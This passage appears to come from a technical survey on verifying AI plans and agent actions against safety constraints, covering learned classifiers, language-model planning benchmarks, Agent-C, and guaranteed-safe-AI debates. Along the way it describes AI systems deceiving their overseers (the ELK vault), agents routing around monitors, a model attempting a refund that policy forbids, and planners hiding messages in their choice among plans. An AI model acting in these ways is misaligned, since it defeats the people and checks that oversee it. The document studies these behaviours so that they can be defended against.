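All these guarantees depend on labels. For the sweets, people marked visible spills in the images. For the wax, a program marked thermal images above a certain brightness. The classifier learns to reproduce these labels and so serves as the latent model's labelling function. Conformal calibration measures how often the classifier disagrees with the labels. If the labels are wrong in some kind of situation, more data and better calibration make the classifier reproduce the mistake more reliably.

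Handwritten models have the same difficulty to a lesser degree. For example, a program has to decide from the tape drive's reports whether archived(report) is true. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI* that a closed gripper does not prove that the robot is holding a cup securely. With a PDDL model, though, someone can at least see which atom is in question and choose a better test for it.

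*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, 2021) describes an extreme case of the problem, in which an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. The system controls many devices, and its plans are too complicated for people to follow, so they judge each plan by the camera footage that a neural network predicts for it. Some plan may let a thief take the diamond and put a screen in front of the camera that shows the diamond still in place. A classifier trained on footage will accept this plan, because the predicted footage looks exactly like footage of a safe diamond.

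The network may well represent the theft somewhere in its latent state, since predicting what the camera will show requires modeling what happens in the vault. One could therefore train a second network to determine from the latent state whether the diamond is still there, using examples for which people know the answer. But this training could produce either a network that outputs what the latent state represents about the diamond or one that predicts what a person watching the footage would believe. The two agree whenever the person is right, so the examples cannot show which one the training has produced.

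The vault is a harder case than the wax or the maze. Color images of the wax did not contain enough information about its temperature, and a thermal camera supplied it. The maze encoder left the block out of the latent state, and an encoder trained on safety labels kept it. In the vault, the latent state may already contain the information, but there are no correct labels for the cases in which people are fooled. More cameras would help only as long as no plan makes all of their images misleading.

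Search makes such errors more likely to matter. In a closed domain, a stronger planner chooses from the same set of valid plans as a weaker one. With a learned classifier, that set also contains the unsafe plans that the classifier wrongly accepts, and a planner that examines more plans finds more of them. If a classifier wrongly accepts 2 percent of unsafe plans and its errors are independent, a search through 300 unsafe plans has a 99.8 percent chance of finding at least one that passes. The planner will choose that plan if it reaches the goal and scores better than the other plans that pass. Calibration on random actions does not account for this, because a planner does not pick its actions at random. Mootz and colleagues leave extending the calibration to a planner's own proposals for future work.

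### Can the order of events matter too?

The latent filters described here forbid states. Their classifiers evaluate one latent state at a time, so the filters correspond to an "always" constraint. Alshiekh and colleagues' shield enforces a rule about sequences, that the valve must keep its setting for three seconds, but it relies on a handwritten abstraction and a given labelling function.

A latent state could record the past by itself, but the world model for the sweets receives only the last three images at 15 images per second, or a fifth of a second of history. Nakamura and colleagues use a model with a longer memory in their simulations. But training encourages such a model to retain information that helps it predict and reconstruct observations. If a warning to the owner of a file doesn't affect later images, training doesn't encourage the model to retain it.

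The automata that enforce ordering constraints in PDDL suggest another way. A classifier could detect the two events, "notified" and "space is free", and a three-state automaton could keep the record outside the network. The safety value would then depend on the pair (z, q), where q is the automaton's state:

V(z, q) = min{ m(q), max over a of V(f(z, a), q′) }.

Here m(q) is negative if q is the "violated" state and positive otherwise, and q′ is the automaton's state after it reads the labels of f(z, a). The equation has the same form as before, so the same learning method should apply.

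The automaton would make the labelling function's errors last longer, though. Suppose no notice has gone out, but at each step the classifier has an independent 1 percent chance of wrongly detecting one. After 50 steps, there is about a 40 percent chance that the automaton has moved to "cleared". It never leaves that state, so from then on the filter would allow every deletion, even if the classifier were right at every later step.

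## Do language models keep to constraints when they plan?

A user can also give a language model a description of the disk and the goal, and ask it to write a plan as a list of actions. The model's training text gives it background knowledge that the disk's PDDL files lack, for example that people usually want to keep the only copy of a report. But the model does not have to compute the state after each action before it writes the next, and nothing checks the resulting trajectory against a constraint formula. The plan may therefore break a constraint or contain an action whose preconditions are false.

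How often this happens depends on whether the prompt mentions the danger, and on whether another program checks what the model writes.

### When nobody states the danger

In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave 23 language models planning tasks for robots without telling the models what to avoid. In one task, a robot has to put down a knife while a child is near the table. Placing the knife on the table and shutting it in a drawer both achieve the goal, but only the drawer keeps it out of the child's reach.

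The DESPITE benchmark contains 12,279 tasks, each in two versions. The language model is given the basic version, which lists the objects, actions, goal and atoms about the surroundings, such as child-near(table). The other version adds a danger counter d that starts at 0. In the knife task, placing the knife on the table raises d if a child is near the table. A plan is safe if it reaches the goal and d is still 0 at the end. A validator calculates this from the listed effects, without using another language model as a judge.

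A disk task of this kind would increase d whenever delete(f) is applied while archived(f) is false. The language model's input would include the fact that the report is not on tape, but not the rule that deleting it counts as a danger. A classical planner could return the one-step plan for the basic version, but not if it were also given the counter and a goal that included d = 0. DESPITE therefore measures how well a language model's background knowledge makes up for a rule the model was not given.

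Zhang and colleagues report three main rates for each model:

- Feasibility (F) is the share of tasks on which the plan reaches the goal.
- Safety (S) is the share on which it reaches the goal without triggering a danger.
- Safety intention (SI) is the share on which the plan triggers no danger when the validator makes each action's preconditions true before carrying it out. A plan that avoids the danger but fails for another reason still counts.

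All 23 models were tested on 1,044 tasks, which were chosen because a panel of seven models had found them difficult. The table shows six of the 23 models.

| Model | F | S | SI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 99.6% | 71.3% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 99.5% | 81.0% | 81.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 99.3% | 56.3% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 44.8% | 50.3% |
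| Llama 3.1 405B | 52.5% | 21.6% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.5% | 0.0% | 41.4% |

Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the best planner, failing to produce a working plan on only 0.4 percent of the tasks, but its plans were dangerous on 28.3 percent. Zhang and colleagues ran the commercial models in November 2025, and developers have since released newer ones.

These rates are worse than they would be on the whole benchmark because the test used tasks selected for difficulty. But the remaining tasks are not trivial, since Mistral Large, which was not in the main test, produced safe, working plans for only 64 of 100 sampled tasks. The dangers vary in seriousness, and one of the less serious is a kitchen robot salting a dish without checking how salty it already is. A language model wrote the danger conditions, and human reviewers rejected about a third of the tasks that had passed the automatic checks.

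### Better planning without better judgment

The 18 open models in the test range from 3 billion to 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. On average, a tenfold increase in parameters raised feasibility by 26.8 percentage points, safety by 12.0 and safety intention by only 4.5. Larger models thus produced more safe plans mainly because more of their plans worked. Written-out reasoning had a similar effect on DeepSeek V3.2, raising feasibility from 51.4 to 99.3 percent but safety intention only from 46.4 to 56.9 percent. GPT-5 and two Gemini models had higher safety intention, between 71 and 81 percent. The published descriptions of their training are too general to explain why.

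Zhang and colleagues summarize the relation between the three rates as

S ≈ F × SI.

If a plan works, the validator has no preconditions to repair, so the plan counts towards SI exactly when it is safe. S therefore equals F times the share of *working* plans that avoid danger. The approximation replaces that share with SI, which covers all plans. A linear fit of S to F × SI accounts for 99 percent of the variation in S across the 23 models.

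For GPT-5, the product is 0.995 × 0.814, or 81.0 percent, which is also the measured value. The two match because nearly all of GPT-5's plans work. For Llama 3.1 405B, the product is 27.3 percent and the measured value is 21.6 percent, so its working plans avoid danger less often than its plans in general, possibly because some broken plans leave out the dangerous step by accident. The formula is still useful for the strongest planners, because when F is close to 100 percent, S can rise only if the model avoids more dangers.

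Some harms were harder to avoid than others. Tasks that risked breaching privacy or social norms made up 18.4 percent of the tasks on which no model failed the safety test, and 40.0 percent of those on which all seven failed. These tasks had shorter reference plans on average, so the difference is not due to longer plans. At least one model produced an unsafe plan for 74.1 percent of the tasks that put objects or the environment at risk, compared with 65.2 percent of those that put people at risk. Harm to objects or the environment is the kind of side effect that Klassen and colleagues' planners try to avoid.

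Adding between 2 and 64 unnecessary actions to 50 tasks lowered the models' safety rates by an average of 18.6 percentage points. GPT-5 mini still reached nearly every goal, but its safety rate fell by 22.9 points. A real computer offers far more commands than a task needs, so the safety rates measured without the extra actions may be too optimistic.

### When the prompt states the constraint

In *LexiCon*, the prompt lists every constraint, so the language model does not have to guess what the user wants. The benchmark's program computes a shortest plan for an ordinary planning problem, then adds PDDL3 constraints that make the shortest valid plan longer but leave the problem solvable. Fixed templates turn the problem into English, with an "always" constraint becoming a sentence that says an expression must hold in every state.

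To check an answer, the program translates the model's actions into PDDL, replacing a misspelled action with the closest valid one. A lifted variant of TCORE compiles away the problem's constraints, and a plan validator tests the plan on the resulting problem. If the plan is valid, the program compares its length with that of the shortest valid plan.

In one problem, an agent has to reach a red ball. Without constraints, four actions are enough. With constraints, a green door must stay locked, the agent must visit a certain room, and a purple box must be in another room at that point or later. The shortest plan now has 14 actions. Three reasoning models answered with invalid plans:

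- OpenAI's o3 tried to pick up the box when the agent was not facing it.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to put the box down when the agent was facing a door instead of an empty space.
- DeepSeek R1 never took the box to the required room.

Only R1's failure was a matter of leaving a constraint out. The other two plans contained impossible actions.

Each of the five environments had 30 problems for each number of constraints. The table shows how often o3 found a shortest valid plan in the blocks environment.

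| Constraints | Shortest valid plan found |
|---|---|
| 1 | 76% |
| 3 | 30% |
| 5 | 26% |
| 7 | 10% |
| 10 | 0% |

Some of o3's other plans may have been valid but too long. However, on most problems with ten constraints, most of the models found no valid plan of any length. Models without reasoning usually failed as soon as there was more than one constraint. More constraints also made the shortest plans longer, so the decline does not show how much of the difficulty comes from remembering the constraints and how much from keeping track of a long plan.

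*Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* reports a similar drop for rules that people wrote. Adding a one-sentence constraint consistently halved performance across four reasoning models and four datasets, both when the model wrote the plan itself and when it wrote a formal description for a planner to solve.

### Training on verified plans

A language model may do better if its training includes plans that obey constraints. *SafeGen-LLM* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained small open models on four domains, which were stacking blocks, ferrying cars, moving objects with a robot's grippers, and tightening nuts. The researchers wrote PDDL3 constraints for each domain, such as requiring one nut to be tight before another. The planner OPTIC solved the problems, and the validator VAL confirmed the solutions.

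In training, the model first learned to reproduce the verified plans. Then it generated several plans for each problem, VAL classified them, and reinforcement learning made the better ones more likely. Valid plans earned the highest reward, and among the plans VAL could read, those that broke a constraint earned the lowest.

The largest of these models, Qwen3 14B, solved almost no problems before training. After training, it solved 95.5 percent of 200 new problems, and only 0.5 percent of its plans broke a constraint, compared with 4.0 percent after the first stage alone. The second stage also reduced the share of Llama 8B's plans that broke a constraint in the ferry domain, from 16 to 4 percent.

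When Fan and colleagues gave Qwen3 14B the same problems in English instead of PDDL, its success rate fell to 84.0 percent and its rate of constraint violations rose to 4.0 percent. A planner that solves a correctly compiled problem produces a plan that does not violate the constraints.

*SLoSa* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used the same four domains but chose the training problems more strictly, keeping a constrained problem only if the constraint ruled out the plan that a classical planner had found without it. This stops the language model from learning to copy ordinary plans that happen to comply. In the disk example, a problem with a rule against deleting the photo would be excluded if the ordinary plan deletes the report.

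They compared their small models with two recent commercial ones on 200 test problems. Each output belongs to exactly one column.

| Model | Valid plan | Impossible action | Constraint violation | Unreadable plan or goal missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.5% | 73.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31.0% | 55.5% | 0.0% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3 4B, before training | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
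| Qwen3 4B, after both stages | 70.5% | 25.0% | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3 14B, after both stages | 76.0% | 22.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% |

The column for constraint violations covers only plans in which every action is possible, because the verifier stops at the first failure and tests the constraints only after the actions pass. Qwen3 4B had no recorded violations before training because nearly all its outputs were unreadable. GPT-5.6 Sol produced 54 plans that the verifier could execute, and one of them broke a constraint. Nobody knows how many of its other 146 plans would have broken one if their actions had been possible.

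The commercial models might also have done better under other conditions, since Xu and colleagues had all models answer without writing out intermediate steps. In a separate test by Fan and colleagues, with 48 large block-stacking problems and a limit of 300 seconds, the older GPT-5.2 solved every problem, while OPTIC solved 22 and Fast Downward 13. The tests used different problems, but the contrast suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol's 26.5 percent is not a general measure of what such a model can do.

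A better measure of compliance counts only plans that reach the goal. Xu and colleagues calculated it for three versions of Qwen3 4B, each trained on the same number of correct plans and without reinforcement learning.

| Training plans | Plans that reached the goal, of 200 | Of those, plans that broke a constraint |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 35 | 28 (80%) |
| Constraints that changed the plan in half the problems | 112 | 6 (5.4%) |
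| Constraints that changed the plan in every problem | 119 | 1 (0.8%) |

So the model learned to follow constraints in these domains from examples in which the constraint makes a difference, but the tests do not show that it would follow them elsewhere. When Fan and colleagues speak of generalization across domains, they mean that one model can handle new problems in all four of its training domains. Xu and colleagues also tried two household simulators, but trained a separate model for each. A user who gives such a model a domain file for disks and tapes would be using it in a domain that neither test covered.

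### Checking the plan before anyone carries it out

A user can check the finished plan with a validator instead of relying on the model's training. If the validator finds an error, it can send a description back to the model for another attempt.

Fan and colleagues used one such system, SafePilot. It obtained a valid plan for 25.0 percent of the problems with the untrained Qwen3 14B and for 97.5 percent with the trained model, when it needed 1.16 attempts on average. The check prevents invalid plans from reaching the robot, but a model that keeps making the same kind of mistake may never produce a valid one.

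Xu and colleagues used a similar check on a real robot arm that stacks blocks. A second model converted pictures of the initial and desired arrangements, along with a safety rule in English, into a PDDL3 problem. Qwen3 4B then produced a plan, and the arm moved only if the verifier accepted it. In 60 trials, the verifier accepted 36 plans. The arm completed 27 of these and failed on the other nine because it placed a block inaccurately or could not reach the top of the stack. All nine plans were valid in the PDDL model, but the verifier had no information about the arm's precision or reach.

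### Checking each call before it happens

Many language models now act as agents, choosing actions during a task instead of planning them all beforehand. They act by calling tools, which are functions that a program runs for them, for example to look up an order or issue a refund. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed Agent-C to enforce rules about the order of these calls.

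Agent-C keeps a trace, a list of the tool calls so far with their inputs and outputs and the relevant information from the tools' databases. As the language model writes a new call, Agent-C checks whether the call would make the trace violate a rule. To do this, it translates the rule into logic and passes it to a solver, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can be true together. If the call would break the rule, Agent-C discards it before any tool runs and has the model generate another, until a call complies or Agent-C reaches a limit on retries.

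With an open model, Agent-C can replace a single argument partway through a call. Commercial providers do not reveal the probabilities this requires, so with their models Agent-C must discard and regenerate the whole call.

One of Kamath and colleagues' examples is a shop's customer service. The agent must identify a customer by email address before it reads the details of an order. In the pure-past notation, the core of the rule is

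H (read(o) → Y O found(owner(o))).

Here read(o) means that the agent reads order o, and found(u) means that a search by email address has returned customer u. The rule therefore requires that a search has found the order's owner before the agent reads the order. Agent-C's version also requires that the order exists.

Suppose order 17 belongs to Sofia, and the model proposes to read it. The decision depends on the trace.

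| Trace so far | Call to read order 17 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No calls | Blocked | No search has taken place |
| A search found no customer | Blocked | The search failed |
| A search found Omar | Blocked | The order belongs to someone else |
| A search found Sofia | Allowed | The search found the order's owner |

In the first case, Agent-C steers the model towards searching for the customer and allows the same call after the search. The rule works like a precondition that TCORE might add to an action, but the agent's program applies it during execution and can look up the order's real owner in the shop's database.

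Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on simulated retail and airline customer service. Compliance with the rules rose to 100 percent with both models, from 77.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 83.7 percent with GPT-5. The share of tasks the agent completed within the rules also rose slightly, from 71.8 to 75.2 percent with Claude and from 66.1 to 70.6 percent with GPT-5.

The same tests show that giving a model a written instruction does not guarantee that it will comply. One policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this policy in its instructions, but when a simulated customer insisted on a refund to a PayPal account, it tried to make the payment. With Agent-C, the agent declined and passed the case to a human employee.

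### What the order of calls leaves open

Agent-C's guarantee covers the recorded calls and the database values that the rules mention, but not everything a call does. If the function for reading an order also sent a summary to an outdated email address, the trace would still comply with the rules.

The guarantee also depends on which tools the rules cover. Suppose the shop adds a function that exports all of a customer's orders, but the rule applies only to the function that reads a single order. The language model could then fetch Sofia's order 17 through the export function without identifying her first. The developers would have to add a rule for the new tool or, better, one that covers every tool that returns order details.

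Even the fourth row of the table may be a mistake. Anyone who knows Sofia's email address can pass the search, so "found Sofia" does not prove that the customer is Sofia. The formula is true and the events are recorded in the right order, but the shop has treated an email address as proof of identity.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, describes an experiment in which blocking helped much less. A monitor stopped 94 percent of unsafe actions by customer service agents, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5 percent of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe ways to proceed. This resembles the nearest unblocked strategy problem, though here the agents were already using the alternatives within a single task.

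Agents with Agent-C completed far more tasks safely in the same family of tests, τ-bench. One possible reason is that Agent-C guides the model to a call that complies, while a monitor that only blocks calls leaves the model to find another way. But the two results come from separate experiments. Dantas and colleagues give their lowest certainty rating to seven of the review's nine main findings, each of which rests on one or two studies in narrow domains.

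### Translating a rule into a formula

A validator and Agent-C both need a formal rule, whereas most users state their wishes in ordinary language. A language model can translate them into a formal rule, but it can get the rule wrong before planning starts.

Suppose the disk's user writes "Tell the owner before you free any space", and a language model translates this as

```
(sometime-before (notified) (space-free))
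```

The arguments are in the wrong order. PDDL3 lists the later event first, so this constraint requires free space before any notice. A plan that never sends a notice satisfies the constraint, so "load-tape, archive(report), delete(report)" is valid even though the owner never hears about the deletion. All six plans that were correct under the user's rule violate the constraint because they send the notice first.

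The usual technical checks would not reveal the mistake, because the file has no syntax errors, a planner finds a plan, and VAL accepts the plan. The formula must also mean the same as the sentence, and translations do much worse on that test. Zhang and colleagues cite results from Planetarium, a benchmark for translating English into PDDL that Zuo and colleagues published in 2025. Planning software could read 96.1 percent of the files that GPT-4o wrote, and 94.4 percent were solvable, but only 24.8 percent had the right meaning. Dantas and colleagues report that between 24.8 and 34.2 percent of the models' translations on one such benchmark were correct.

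GPT-4o is now an old model, and training can improve translation a lot. In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to write problem files for existing domains. If a planner could not solve a file, the model received the error messages and could revise the file up to five times. Among the files without syntax errors, the share that a planner could solve rose from 9.7 to 80.7 percent. The overlap between the facts in the model's files and those in the reference files rose from 52.9 to 82.8 percent, so many files still differed from the reference.

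The English descriptions in this test came from fixed templates, as in *LexiCon* and the English problems of Fan and colleagues, and each sentence corresponds closely to one part of the PDDL file. An ordinary user's sentence can be more ambiguous. For example, "Tell the owner before you free any space" could mean one notice for the whole job or a new notice before every deletion, and the translator has to choose.

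Feedback from a planner is most useful when the translation makes a problem too hard. In one of Jiang and colleagues' examples, the model omits the connection between two places, so a truck cannot deliver its package. The planner fails, and its error message helps the model find the missing fact. If the model instead omits a safety constraint, the problem becomes easier, so the planner finds a plan and reports no error. A revision process that aims only for solvable files could even remove a correct constraint from a problem that has no safe solution.

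Kamath and colleagues report that leading language models can translate policies from natural language into Agent-C's rules, which would save developers work. But if a translation is wrong, Agent-C enforces the wrong rule, and the agent can comply with it fully while breaking the shop's policy. Translation errors therefore matter for the figures on enforcement as well.

A user can catch some of these errors by giving the validator plans whose correct verdict is obvious. In the disk example, one such plan archives and deletes the report without sending a notice. The validator should reject this plan, but with the reversed constraint it accepts it. To catch the second possible misreading, the user would need another test, such as a plan that sends one notice and then deletes both files.

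## Can an open-ended task be closed enough for a proof?

Even a correctly translated rule protects only what the model represents. The disk's user could list the files and commands that matter, but nobody can list everything that matters on a power grid, in a hospital or on a busy street. Some researchers want to model such places well enough to prove things about them anyway. The alternative is to narrow the task until a small, closed model is adequate.

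### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose the more ambitious approach. They call a system guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative guarantee that rests on three components:

- The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. It can be handwritten or learned.
- The safety specification describes which effects are acceptable.
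- The verifier produces evidence that the system, or one of its outputs, satisfies the specification in the world model.

A PDDL domain, a trajectory constraint and a plan validator form a small system of this kind. Dalrymple and colleagues describe planners as "self-verifying" because they generate only plans that satisfy the specification. But their definition requires a world model that covers every future effect relevant to the specification, which is much more than a disk model covers.

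Without a world model, a verifier can only relate a program's inputs to its outputs. For example, it could prove that a medical program never recommends more than 10 milligrams of a drug, but not that this dose is harmless, because that depends on the patient.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models and specifications on separate scales, by how much safety each would provide if it worked. A level 3 world model can be paired with a specification at a different level.

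| Level | World model | Safety specification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay hidden in the training data | None |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | The judgment of a group of people |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test against their own models | Ordinary language that an AI system interprets |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten formulas for a few properties that are easy to formalize |
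| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly simplify the laws of physics | Formulas in which neural networks define some of the terms |
| 5 | None, because the specification has to hold in every possible world | Formulas that AI systems write and people audit part by part |
| 6 | – | Handwritten formulas for comprehensive safety |
| 7 | – | Everything that people might want, in every context |

By these descriptions, a robot's latent world model is at level 1, and the rule that no file may be lost is a level 3 specification. A third scale grades verifiers from 0 to 10. Ordinary testing is near the bottom, and Dalrymple and colleagues consider only levels 8 to 10 strong enough. A level 9 verifier, for instance, proves an upper limit on the probability of failure.

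The guarantee can account for errors in the world model. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If a proof in the model covers n steps, the real system stays safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 0.1 percent, this lower bound is about 90 percent for 100 steps and 37 percent for 1,000. But ε has to come from evidence about the world, because no proof inside the model can supply it.

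### The Safeguarded AI programme in 2026

The main attempt to build such systems is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple started it in 2024 to show that advanced AI can do valuable work in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees. He intended this to help build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

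The programme has since changed direction. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely and concentrates on making society more resilient. ARIA had already decided in late 2025 to spend £18 million on tools for modelling and proof instead of on training specialized AI models. ARIA (2025) said in an interview that it had stopped selecting a team for the training because it expected general AI models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway.

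ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists the programme's budget as £59 million. ARIA has dropped a planned call for projects that control physical systems and is putting £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects. These will test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. Earlier projects will continue to their planned end. One of those teams interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and is now developing tools with industrial partners. The programme ends in late 2027.

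Ammann says the programme is starting with cybersecurity because the work is urgent and its prospects are unusually good. The change also brings the programme closer to a closed domain, since a programming language defines what each instruction does and nothing similar exists for a power grid. Dalrymple, now the programme's technical adviser, has also lowered his expectations. He told The Guardian that a complete guarantee of reliability may not arrive in time, so the most realistic course is to control and limit the harm, according to Storyboard18's *World running out of time for AI safety* (2026).

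### Does the model contain what really happens?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that proofs apply to symbols and not to physical things. Engineers used the verification tool PropCheck to show that bugs would not make the Perseverance Mars lander's onboard software fail. They did not prove that the lander would land, or that a defective transistor would not stop the computer. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for about 20 percent of the risk of failure on Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave about 80 percent of that risk.

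In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that a proof about a world model shifts the difficulty to showing that the model matches the world. He would rather have researchers spend that time working directly on what could go wrong.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a coauthor of the position paper, answers both critics. It accepts that the guarantee concerns a model but argues that the model can be a sound overapproximation instead of an exact description. A sound overapproximation allows everything that could really happen and possibly more. For example, the model might only limit a temperature to below 50 degrees, without predicting its value.

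Let R be the set of trajectories that can really occur, M the set that the model allows, and S the set that satisfies the safety specification. If R ⊆ M and M ⊆ S, then R ⊆ S. The verifier proves that M ⊆ S, but Dickson doubts that anyone can establish R ⊆ M. Making the model more cautious enlarges M, which makes it more likely to contain R but harder to fit inside S. In the disk example, a very cautious model could allow any tape to become unreadable at any time. That model would cover the bad tape that broke the original guarantee, but no plan that deletes a file would then be provably safe.

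The coauthor's example of a useful inexact model is the simulator used to train a Google DeepMind table-tennis robot. The simulator represents the soft rubber on the bat with three extra springs, and the robot trained there beats most people. But the simulator has no proven error bound, so the robot's success doesn't show that the model contains R.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This supports only part of what a proof needs, because a system can predict whether its own plan will succeed without representing everything the plan might damage, and people may not be able to audit the model it uses.

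### Harm, biology and people

The disagreement is sharpest over DNA. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a system that verifies, for any DNA sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a set limit. Dickson thinks this would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell of 2 billion atoms, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need the body's starting state. Scientists at Google recently mapped a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

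The coauthor proposes replacing the simulation with a conservative test. To show that a virus cannot infect people, one would model whether any pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells would let the virus in. This requires modeling only a tiny patch of cell membrane instead of a body. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, because they have to enter cells too.

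Even if this test worked, it would not cover every harm. Dickson notes that someone could use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a harmful sequence directly into a cell's DNA, without needing a protein to let it in. A commenter on Dickson's essay points out that Dalrymple and colleagues also propose something narrower, a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A list of pathogens is much easier to check than "harm", but it does not cover unlisted pathogens.

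Software has the same difficulty once it affects other systems. In the LessWrong discussion of Dickson's essay, a commenter considers it feasible to prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. Proving that the program's ordinary requests will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database is much harder, because the specification would have to describe every system the program might reach.

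Steve Omohundro, a coauthor of the position paper, replies in the same discussion that engineers should design systems to be verifiable, starting with infrastructure. For the database, this means proving that its code, which its developers at least know, withstands hostile requests, instead of proving that every program in the world is harmless to it.

Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that specifying correct behavior has limits in principle as well as in practice. One result is that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. This alone does not rule out useful proofs, since planners solve many practical problems even though classical planning is PSPACE-complete. The database example is a more serious obstacle because nobody can write the specification.

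Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a set of possible human behaviors and requiring the specification to hold for all of them. Whether the result is useful again depends on the size of the set. If a self-driving car has to allow for any pedestrian jumping into the road at any moment, it can hardly pass anyone at normal speed. If a chatbot has to allow for readers who might believe and act on anything, almost no answer is provably safe. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone would construct such a set for human psychology. The piece concedes that natural language is too open for this approach and does not recommend it for chatbots.

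### Watching for errors and falling back

Proponents also want a second safeguard in case the model is wrong. A runtime monitor would compare what happens with what the model predicted, and a simpler backup system would take over if the two diverged. Switching the AI off is not always enough, since a moving car, for example, still needs a driver.

The black-box simplex architecture also removes the need to prove that the advanced controller is safe for a whole journey, which answers Dickson's complaint that guarantees may cover only short periods. Before the advanced controller acts, a program checks whether the backup could still bring the system to safety after the next step or two. If so, the advanced controller may act. If not, the backup takes over.

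But this works only if a safe way back exists and the system detects the error in time. On the disk, no backup controller can restore a deleted file, and an unreadable tape may look normal until someone tries to read it. The check on the backup controller also uses the world model, so an error in the model can make a dangerous state look recoverable.

### A service that can only output plans

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) suggests building AI as a collection of services instead of one agent that pursues goals in the world at large. Each service does a bounded task, such as translating a document or proposing a design, with bounded time and resources. A service can be highly capable at its task without having any goal beyond it. Dalrymple credits Drexler's Open Agency Model (2023) with separating the work of specifying a problem, solving it and checking the solution.

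These ideas suggest three safeguards for a service that outputs plans. The service writes its plans in a small language with a fixed list of operations. An executor carries out these operations and can do nothing else. A validator that shares no code with the planner checks every plan before it runs. Omohundro recommends the same division of labor, in which a trusted system uses little computation to check a proof from an untrusted AI.

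Take a clinic with one scanner and three slots, on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. Ana has Monday and needs her scan by Tuesday. Ben has Tuesday, and Wednesday is free. The scanner then breaks down and needs all of Monday for repairs. The service may use only two operations:

| Operation | Precondition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| move(p, d) | Day d is free | Patient p has day d, and p's old day becomes free |
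| notify(p) | Patient p has a slot | The clinic sends p a fixed message with the current day |

The goal is to clear Monday and tell both patients their new days. An "always" constraint keeps Ana on Monday or Tuesday. Two patients can occupy three slots in six ways. Four of these respect Ana's deadline, and only one of the four leaves Monday free. The shortest plan is therefore

move(Ben, Wednesday), move(Ana, Tuesday), notify(Ben), notify(Ana)

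or one of two variants that send the messages in a different order.

A planner could in principle pass a hidden message to another program through its choice between valid plans. In the response, the coauthor proposes limiting this by proving that the solution is unique. The AI can then only give the right answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. If the clinic allows four operations, the service can return any of three plans or none, and these four possible outputs can convey two bits. Fixing the order of the messages would reduce this to one bit. A hospital with hundreds of patients would have far more valid schedules, so a hidden message could be longer.

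The executor needs an account that can change appointment days and send the fixed message, but cannot open medical records or run other programs. The executor also has to lock the calendar while it works. Otherwise a receptionist could give Tuesday to someone else just after Ben moves, and Ana would have no suitable day left.

### Which harms the clinic has excluded

The plan cannot delete a patient's records or buy a second scanner, however capable the planner is, because no sequence of moves and fixed messages does either. This limit applies only to the plan. If the planner's process has internet access, it could cause harm without putting anything in a plan, so the process needs separate containment.

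Small changes to the language can make the task open-ended again. Suppose the developers replace notify(p) with notify(p, text) so that the messages sound friendlier. Ben could then receive an instruction to stop taking his medicine, and the validator could not assess its effect.

Some harms are possible even with the original operations. Each week, the service could move Ben to a later day, so that every plan is valid but he never gets his scan. The clinic could prevent this by setting a deadline for every patient, but someone has to notice the problem first.

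Many other harms become possible again if the service writes its plan in ordinary language, such as "Clear Monday, get Ana in on time and make sure Ben is happy with the change." The step "make sure Ben is happy" has no listed effects, so the validator cannot compute what will follow. A receptionist might persuade Ben by telling him about Ana's illness, and an AI agent with access to email, payments and records might offer him money.

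| Possible harm | Listed operations only | Ordinary language |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's scan is too late | The validator rejects the plan if the calendar has her deadline | The reader has to notice |
| Someone deletes records | No operation can do it | Possible if the reader has access |
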